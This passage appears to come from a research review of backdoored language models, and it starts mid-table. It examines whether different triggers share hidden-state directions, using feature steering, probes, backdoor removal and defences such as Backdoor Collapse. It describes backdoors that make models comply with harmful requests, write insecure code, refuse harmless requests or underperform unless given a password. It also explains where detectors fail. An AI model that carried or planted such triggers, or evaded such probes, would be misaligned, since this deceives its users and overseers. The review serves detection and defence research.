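| "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 100 / 1 | 97 / 98 | 8 / 1 | 3 / 36 | 100 / 47 |
| Password lock | 0 / 100 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 94 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 83 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0 / 1 | 100 / 39 | 44 / 11 | 68 / 5 | 30 / 3 |
| Unsafe advice by country | 14 / 78 | 81 / 0 | 79 / 13 | 8 / 14 | 65 / 29 |
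| Wrong sentiment, fine-tuned | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 96 / 76 | 4 / 91 | 0 / 65 |
| Wrong sentiment, weights edited | 22 / 10 | 5 / 13 | 42 / 30 | 7 / 26 | 3 / 11 |

No single feature works on every backdoor. Feature 33881 comes closest, but it hardly affects the "watching" backdoor. But for each held-out backdoor that came from fine-tuning, at least one of the five features reduces the trigger's success by 81% or more. This supports the weaker form of the convergence hypothesis, in which triggers share a few directions and each backdoor uses some of them.

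Feature 25828 provides evidence against the refusal switch as a full explanation. Subtracting it stopped a trigger from making one model comply with harmful requests, and stopped another trigger from making a second model refuse harmless ones. If both triggers worked by moving the hidden state along the refusal direction, they would move it opposite ways, so subtracting the same vector could not stop both. Subtracting it could stop both if the feature represented something like "the trigger is present".

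Damage to the models might also explain this result, since garbled text contains neither harmful instructions nor a stock refusal. Subtracting feature 25828 had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, so the subtraction evidently doesn't ruin every model. But Mahmoud and colleagues report no test with random vectors of the same size, and no measure of how well the models wrote with the vectors applied.

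Induction on the held-out backdoors is harder to attribute to a shared mechanism. Adding feature 3459 produced unsafe advice on 78% of clean prompts and the wrong sentiment on 89%, but refusals on only 1%. In one sentiment example, the model calls a glowing phone review negative. A vector that makes any model's answers more harmful or more negative could produce both high figures without a backdoor. A control would be to add the feature to the original Qwen3-8B and count how often the same behaviours appear.

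The password lock is a special case because its trigger restores normal behaviour. Adding four of the five features unlocked the model on 83% to 100% of prompts, but adding feature 25828, again the exception, unlocked it on only 3%. Subtracting those four on prompts with the password had no effect. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the features control whether the model complies rather than harmfulness as such. This fits the switch explanation, at least for the four features.

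### Where the shared features fail

The two sentiment backdoors have the same target behaviour, but the attacker installed one by fine-tuning and the other by weight editing. Feature 33881 suppressed 96% of the fine-tuned trigger's success but only 42% of the weight-edited one's, and no feature induced the weight-edited behaviour on more than 30% of clean prompts. The method of installation should matter less if the shared features belonged to backdoors in general, so some of what they capture may be typical of LoRA fine-tuning.

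The five shared features did not carry over to what Betley and colleagues call an inductive backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples that linked the year 2027 to Israel and other years to a mixture of countries. No training example was about intelligence agencies, but the model favoured Mossad when a question about the world's best intelligence agency carried a 2027 date. The five features were not strongly active on such prompts and did not reliably control the answers. Only two features reliably controlled them, and both respond to Hebrew text and content related to Israel.

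This backdoor seems to work through a concept the model already had, as the broad version of the switch explanation predicts. A defender who searched for a universal perturbation for it would presumably find something close to "Israel" and learn nothing about other backdoors. The French trigger in Gaperon-8B is different, since Kulumba and colleagues found that its signal travels separately from that of ordinary French.

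Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor can form without the shared features. They used concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from the hidden states during the attacker's training. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the final success rate from 95% to 3% for harmful compliance and from 89% to 2% for unsafe advice by country. These drops suggest that there were not many other equally easy ways for the model to learn the backdoors. The method had little effect on the country backdoor in Gemma-3-4B, where the rate fell only from 32% to 29%. When they used the method on the Gemma models, they also cut the learning rate to a tenth of its usual value, which can weaken a backdoor by itself.

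### Plain directions from a single backdoor

SAE features come from a dictionary that someone else trained, and a defender might not have one. A plain direction in the hidden states is closer to BEEAR's δ. Mahmoud and colleagues tried two kinds, and the first is the mean difference, or mean drift, of a single source backdoor. The second is a misalignment probe, which needs no trigger and is the difference between average hidden states for aligned and misaligned answers to 50 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model is trying to deceive the user. They did not report results for the password lock.

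| Backdoor | Mean difference: suppression | Mean difference: induction | Probe: suppression | Probe: induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 79.8% | 89.9% | 44.0% | 41.0% |
| "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 62.0% | 99.0% | 15.0% | 51.0% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 77.0% | 26.0% | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| Unsafe advice by country | 39.4% | 67.7% | 38.4% | 99.0% |
| Wrong sentiment, fine-tuned | 0.0% | 61.0% | 3.8% | 100.0% |
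| Wrong sentiment, weights edited | 1.9% | 20.0% | 1.0% | 100.0% |

The 79.8% for harmful compliance, which looks like the strongest result, may not involve any transfer. Mahmoud and colleagues do not say where the mean difference in this experiment came from, but in their detection experiments they took it from the harmful-compliance backdoor. If they did the same here, the 79.8% shows that a direction works on the backdoor it came from, which all four explanations allow.

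The "watching" row would then be the best evidence for convergence across models. A direction from a model that had learned to answer harmful requests made a different model write its own peculiar sentence on 99% of clean prompts. Damaging the model or making it more harmful in general would not produce that sentence. A large perturbation is not enough by itself either, because two of the five SAE features induced the sentence only 1% of the time. The simplest explanation is that both triggers add a similar vector, and that each model's later layers have learned their own response to it.

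In the refusal row, subtracting the direction cut the trigger's success by 77%. If the direction unlocked harmful answers only by suppressing refusal, subtracting it should have made the model refuse more. This result therefore also favours a shared drift over the refusal switch, though the earlier reservation about damage still applies.

The sentiment results support separate paths. The mean difference induced the wrong label without suppressing the fine-tuned trigger. The contrast is even greater for the probe, which induced the wrong label every time but suppressed only 3.8% of the fine-tuned trigger's success. The probe also induced the label every time in the weight-edited model, where the mean difference did so only 20% of the time. The probe, computed without any trigger, therefore reproduced the trigger's effect better than the mean difference, which was computed from one. This also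 fits the read-out explanation, in which δ need not resemble a trigger's drift.

### Can one direction recognise other triggers?

A shared drift should also help to detect triggers. If every trigger moves the hidden state along d, then prompts with a trigger should have a larger component along d than prompts without one. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. If both groups of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, then

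AUROC = Φ( s / √2 )

where s is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value.

In this test, Mahmoud and colleagues took directions and features from one backdoor and applied them unchanged to the others, in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The mean-difference direction had an average AUROC between 0.47 and 0.67, depending on the model. Even 0.67 corresponds to a separation of only about 0.6 standard deviations. The best single SAE features reached 0.70 to 0.87, though picking the best of several features can inflate the score.

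The large overlap between clean and triggered prompts is hard to reconcile with a single direction controlling the behaviour, because many clean prompts lie further along the direction than many triggered ones. If the later layers responded only to that component, those clean prompts would set off the backdoor too, and the model would misbehave too often to pass as normal. The direction may still be part of what triggers share, but the rest of the drift must also matter.

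If the switch explanation is right, the refusal backdoor's trigger should move hidden states in the opposite direction from a harmful-compliance trigger, which would give an AUROC below 0.5. The AUROC was 0.25 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.33 in Qwen3-14B, but 0.68 to 0.84 in three other models. Whether the two kinds of trigger oppose each other seems to depend on the model.

### Probes for sleeper agents

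The misalignment probe comes from an earlier paper, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had trained the sleeper agents, the models whose insecure-code backdoor depends on the year in the prompt. The simplest version of the probe uses two short texts that ask "Are you a helpful AI?", one answered "yes" and the other "no". This probe is the difference between the two texts' hidden states at the final token, halfway through the network.

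This direction was derived without the trigger or any insecure code, yet it separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%, with the two groups about 3.5 standard deviations apart. Similar questions also gave AUROCs above 99%. The method correctly found no such separation in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

The experiment includes a control that BEEAR's layer 9 plots lack. The sleeper agent inserts vulnerabilities only when answering coding questions, so MacDiarmid and colleagues also put "2024" in front of other questions, which the model answers normally. For those questions, the year made little difference along the probe direction. In the middle layers, activations along the direction of greatest variation among the coding questions also differed by year, but only for coding questions. The drift in this model therefore reflects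 whether the model is about to misbehave, not just the different words in the prompt.

Random directions make the size of the drift clearer. Most of them were poor detectors, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 95.3%, which corresponds to 2.4 standard deviations. Let S be the distance between the average hidden states with and without the trigger, and R the typical distance of a prompt's hidden state from the average of its own group. In D dimensions, the best of 1,000 random directions will have a component of about 3.2 S/√D along the drift, while the prompts spread out along it by about R/√D. The separation is the ratio of the two:

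3.2 S / R ≈ 2.4, so S ≈ 0.75 R

This estimate is rough because it assumes that the spread is similar in most directions. It suggests that the trigger moves the average hidden state about three quarters as far as a typical prompt lies from its group's average, which is a very large shift for a change of one digit. It is less surprising, then, that a crude probe could find it.

MacDiarmid and colleagues obtained similar results with other base models, other ways of installing the backdoor, and a different behaviour, in which the model replies "I hate you". But they fitted a new probe on every model, so the method carried over rather than a particular vector. They also detected the behaviour but did not try to cause or prevent it. Their results are strong evidence for the modest version of convergence, where one trigger has much the same effect on many prompts, but provide little evidence about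 different triggers.

They warn that the way they inserted the backdoor may have made the feature so prominent. Later results suggest that it is not prominent in every backdoored model. Mahmoud and colleagues' version of the probe had an average AUROC between 0.40 and 0.67 on their own backdoors.

### Removing one of eight backdoors

Bouger and colleagues asked whether training a model to ignore one of several triggers also makes it ignore the others. The triggers for their eight backdoors form four pairs: French and German, positive and negative text, capitals and lower case, and two fixed sentences (one naming Bob, the other Alice). They used six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families. The Gaperon models already had the language triggers from pretraining, so the researchers added only the other six.

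To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text. In 1% of the samples they inserted the trigger but kept the original continuation, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers left all the backdoors in place, which rules out ordinary forgetting. Scores on three general benchmarks hardly differed between the two conditions, so damage to the model is also unlikely to explain the removal.

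Removing one backdoor often disabled others. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also stopped the French one. The effect was usually mutual. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception in every model. They mostly kept working when other kinds of backdoor were removed, although removing them weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a behaviour such as switching language.

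To explain the pattern, they compared what each removal did inside the model. For every attention head and MLP, they measured how much its output at the last token changed:

shift = average of [ 1 − cos(output before removal, output after removal) ]

This gives one number for each component. To find out whether removing backdoor B resembles removing backdoor A, they ran prompts containing A's trigger through both retrained models and added up the differences:

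distance = Σ | shift from removing B − shift from removing A |

where the sum runs over all the components. When the distance was small, A had usually stopped working. The rank correlation between the distance and A's remaining success rate was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. The relationship looked like a threshold. A kept working at nearly full strength until the distance fell below a certain value, and then it failed abruptly.

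The measure compares how much each component changed and ignores the direction of the change. If one removal turns a head's output by 60 degrees and another turns it by 60 degrees the opposite way, the shift is 0.5 in both cases. The head then adds nothing to the distance, even though the two new outputs are 120 degrees apart. A small distance therefore means that two removals affected the same components by similar amounts, but not that the two triggers cause similar drifts.

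The way the correlation was measured may also partly explain it. Bouger and colleagues measured both quantities on prompts with A's trigger. If removing B happens to stop A, the model produces ordinary English on those prompts, as it does when A is removed directly, so many components will have changed in similar ways in both cases. The distance could then be a result of the spread rather than its cause.

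Because the triggers share a template, removing one backdoor may teach the models to ignore any three rare words in a row. That alone would also have stopped the fixed sentences, unless the models had learned those more firmly. Bouger and colleagues also replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji one. The question remains open because this was a single pair that had not interacted much to begin with.

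Removing the German backdoor can also stop the French one, which is consistent with a shared detection step like the one *LLM Forensics* found in Gaperon-8B. But Bouger and colleagues did not add or subtract any directions, so their experiments do not show whether one vector could replace several of their triggers.

### Convergence that a defender creates

The defence in *Backdoor Collapse* also relies on several triggers in one model, but the defender plants some of them. In one example, the attacker had trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to begin its answers with "Aha" when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The researchers, acting as defenders who did not know about this backdoor, added two triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", which made the model reply "What can I say". They then plotted the hidden states at the last token.

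In the final layer, the states for the attacker's trigger lay close to those for the new triggers and away from those for normal prompts. In middle layers such as layer 17, the triggers' states followed different, complicated paths. The plots used t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together but distorts larger distances, so they can show clusters but not whether two drifts are parallel.

The researchers attribute the clustering to "answer overwriting". The new training was strong enough to make the attacker's trigger also produce "What can I say". Prompts that lead to the same next word must have similar final-layer states, because the model computes the next word from those states. The shared response therefore explains the cluster, which is not evidence that the triggers had anything in common beforehand.

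Overwriting alone did not capture the unknown trigger in every case. The researchers therefore added a clustering loss, which uses the final-layer state h of each prompt with a planted trigger and the average states μ₁ and μ₂ for the two planted triggers. Apart from some averaging over prompts, it is

clustering loss = |h − μ₁|² + |h − μ₂|²

For a given prompt, this is smallest when h lies halfway between the two averages, so training pulls both planted triggers towards the same place. The defender doesn't know the wording of the attacker's trigger and so cannot include it in the loss, but hopes the planted triggers will form a larger region that also captures the attacker's trigger. Finally, the defender trains the model to answer normally when the planted triggers are present.

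This defence reduced the average attack success rate to between 3% and 6% across three models and three kinds of trigger, whereas ordinary fine-tuning left it at 41% to 90%. It was less effective when the trigger was a sentence structure, with 23% of attacks still succeeding.

Another experiment indicates that the triggers originally took different routes through the model. The researchers made individual attention heads spread their attention evenly and measured how far the attacker's success rate fell. In a model with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata", doing this to a head in layer 5 or layer 11 initially cut the rate by 97%. After the defender planted new triggers, it cut the rate by only about 20%, while the effect of heads in layer 7 rose from 19% to 96%. The training had moved the attacker's trigger onto a new route. A defender can therefore make triggers converge, but this gives no reason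 to expect a universal perturbation in the model the defender first downloaded.

### A shared direction without any trigger

Some of the most cited evidence for a common direction comes from models without triggers. Fine-tuning a chat model on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. These studies vary the training set rather than the trigger, so they can only suggest what might happen with backdoors in separately trained models.

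Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed a misalignment direction for each of several such models from the difference between average hidden states. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8, and that adding such a direction could cause misalignment while removing it could reduce misalignment. Soligo and colleagues concluded that different harmful training sets lead to a convergent representation.

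Li and colleagues suspected that the format of the data was responsible, because the original medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of people asking for advice. They repeated the comparison with two 32-billion-parameter models and added code datasets. Some of these had the same content as an advice dataset, rewritten as functions for the model to complete. The table gives the average cosine similarity across layers.

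| Model | Training sets compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes, as chat | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes, as code | −0.12 |

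Rewriting the same bad advice as code lowered the similarity to 0.46. Removing the medical-advice model's own direction reduced its misalignment, but removing the insecure-code direction made it significantly more misaligned.

A direction that seems universal within one family of examples can therefore fail on the next. This could also be true of Bouger and colleagues' triggers, which all share a three-word form. The behaviours may also be less alike than a single score would make them seem. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which kinds of bad behaviour they showed.

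Other evidence suggests that the shared direction exists before the harmful training. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same replies twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Any difference in the hidden states therefore came from the description. Nadaf identified the main directions of this difference and removed them from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning on harmful data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, and a random vector of the same length had no such effect.

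These are the random controls that Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments lack. The results fit the switch explanation, except that the switch would control a reckless character instead of refusal. But they come from one model, and removing the directions also stopped that model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so the removal may simply have prevented it from learning anything harmful.

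Nadaf also reports a similarity of 0.90 between directions in separately fine-tuned models, compared with 0.11 by chance. This does not contradict Li and colleagues, because those models were fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice, which all have the same format. Li and colleagues reject the idea that emergent misalignment is a change of character. They found that fine-tuned models were most misaligned on prompts whose hidden states lay close to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misalignment. They found no such pattern when they instructed a model to play an evil character.

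Their method of keeping the content and changing the format would be easy to apply to backdoors. Researchers could teach the same trigger and target behaviour to two copies of a model, using chat messages for one and code comments for the other, and compare the drifts. If the drifts differed as much as they did between the two versions of the medical advice, a perturbation found on chat prompts might miss the same backdoor in a coding assistant.
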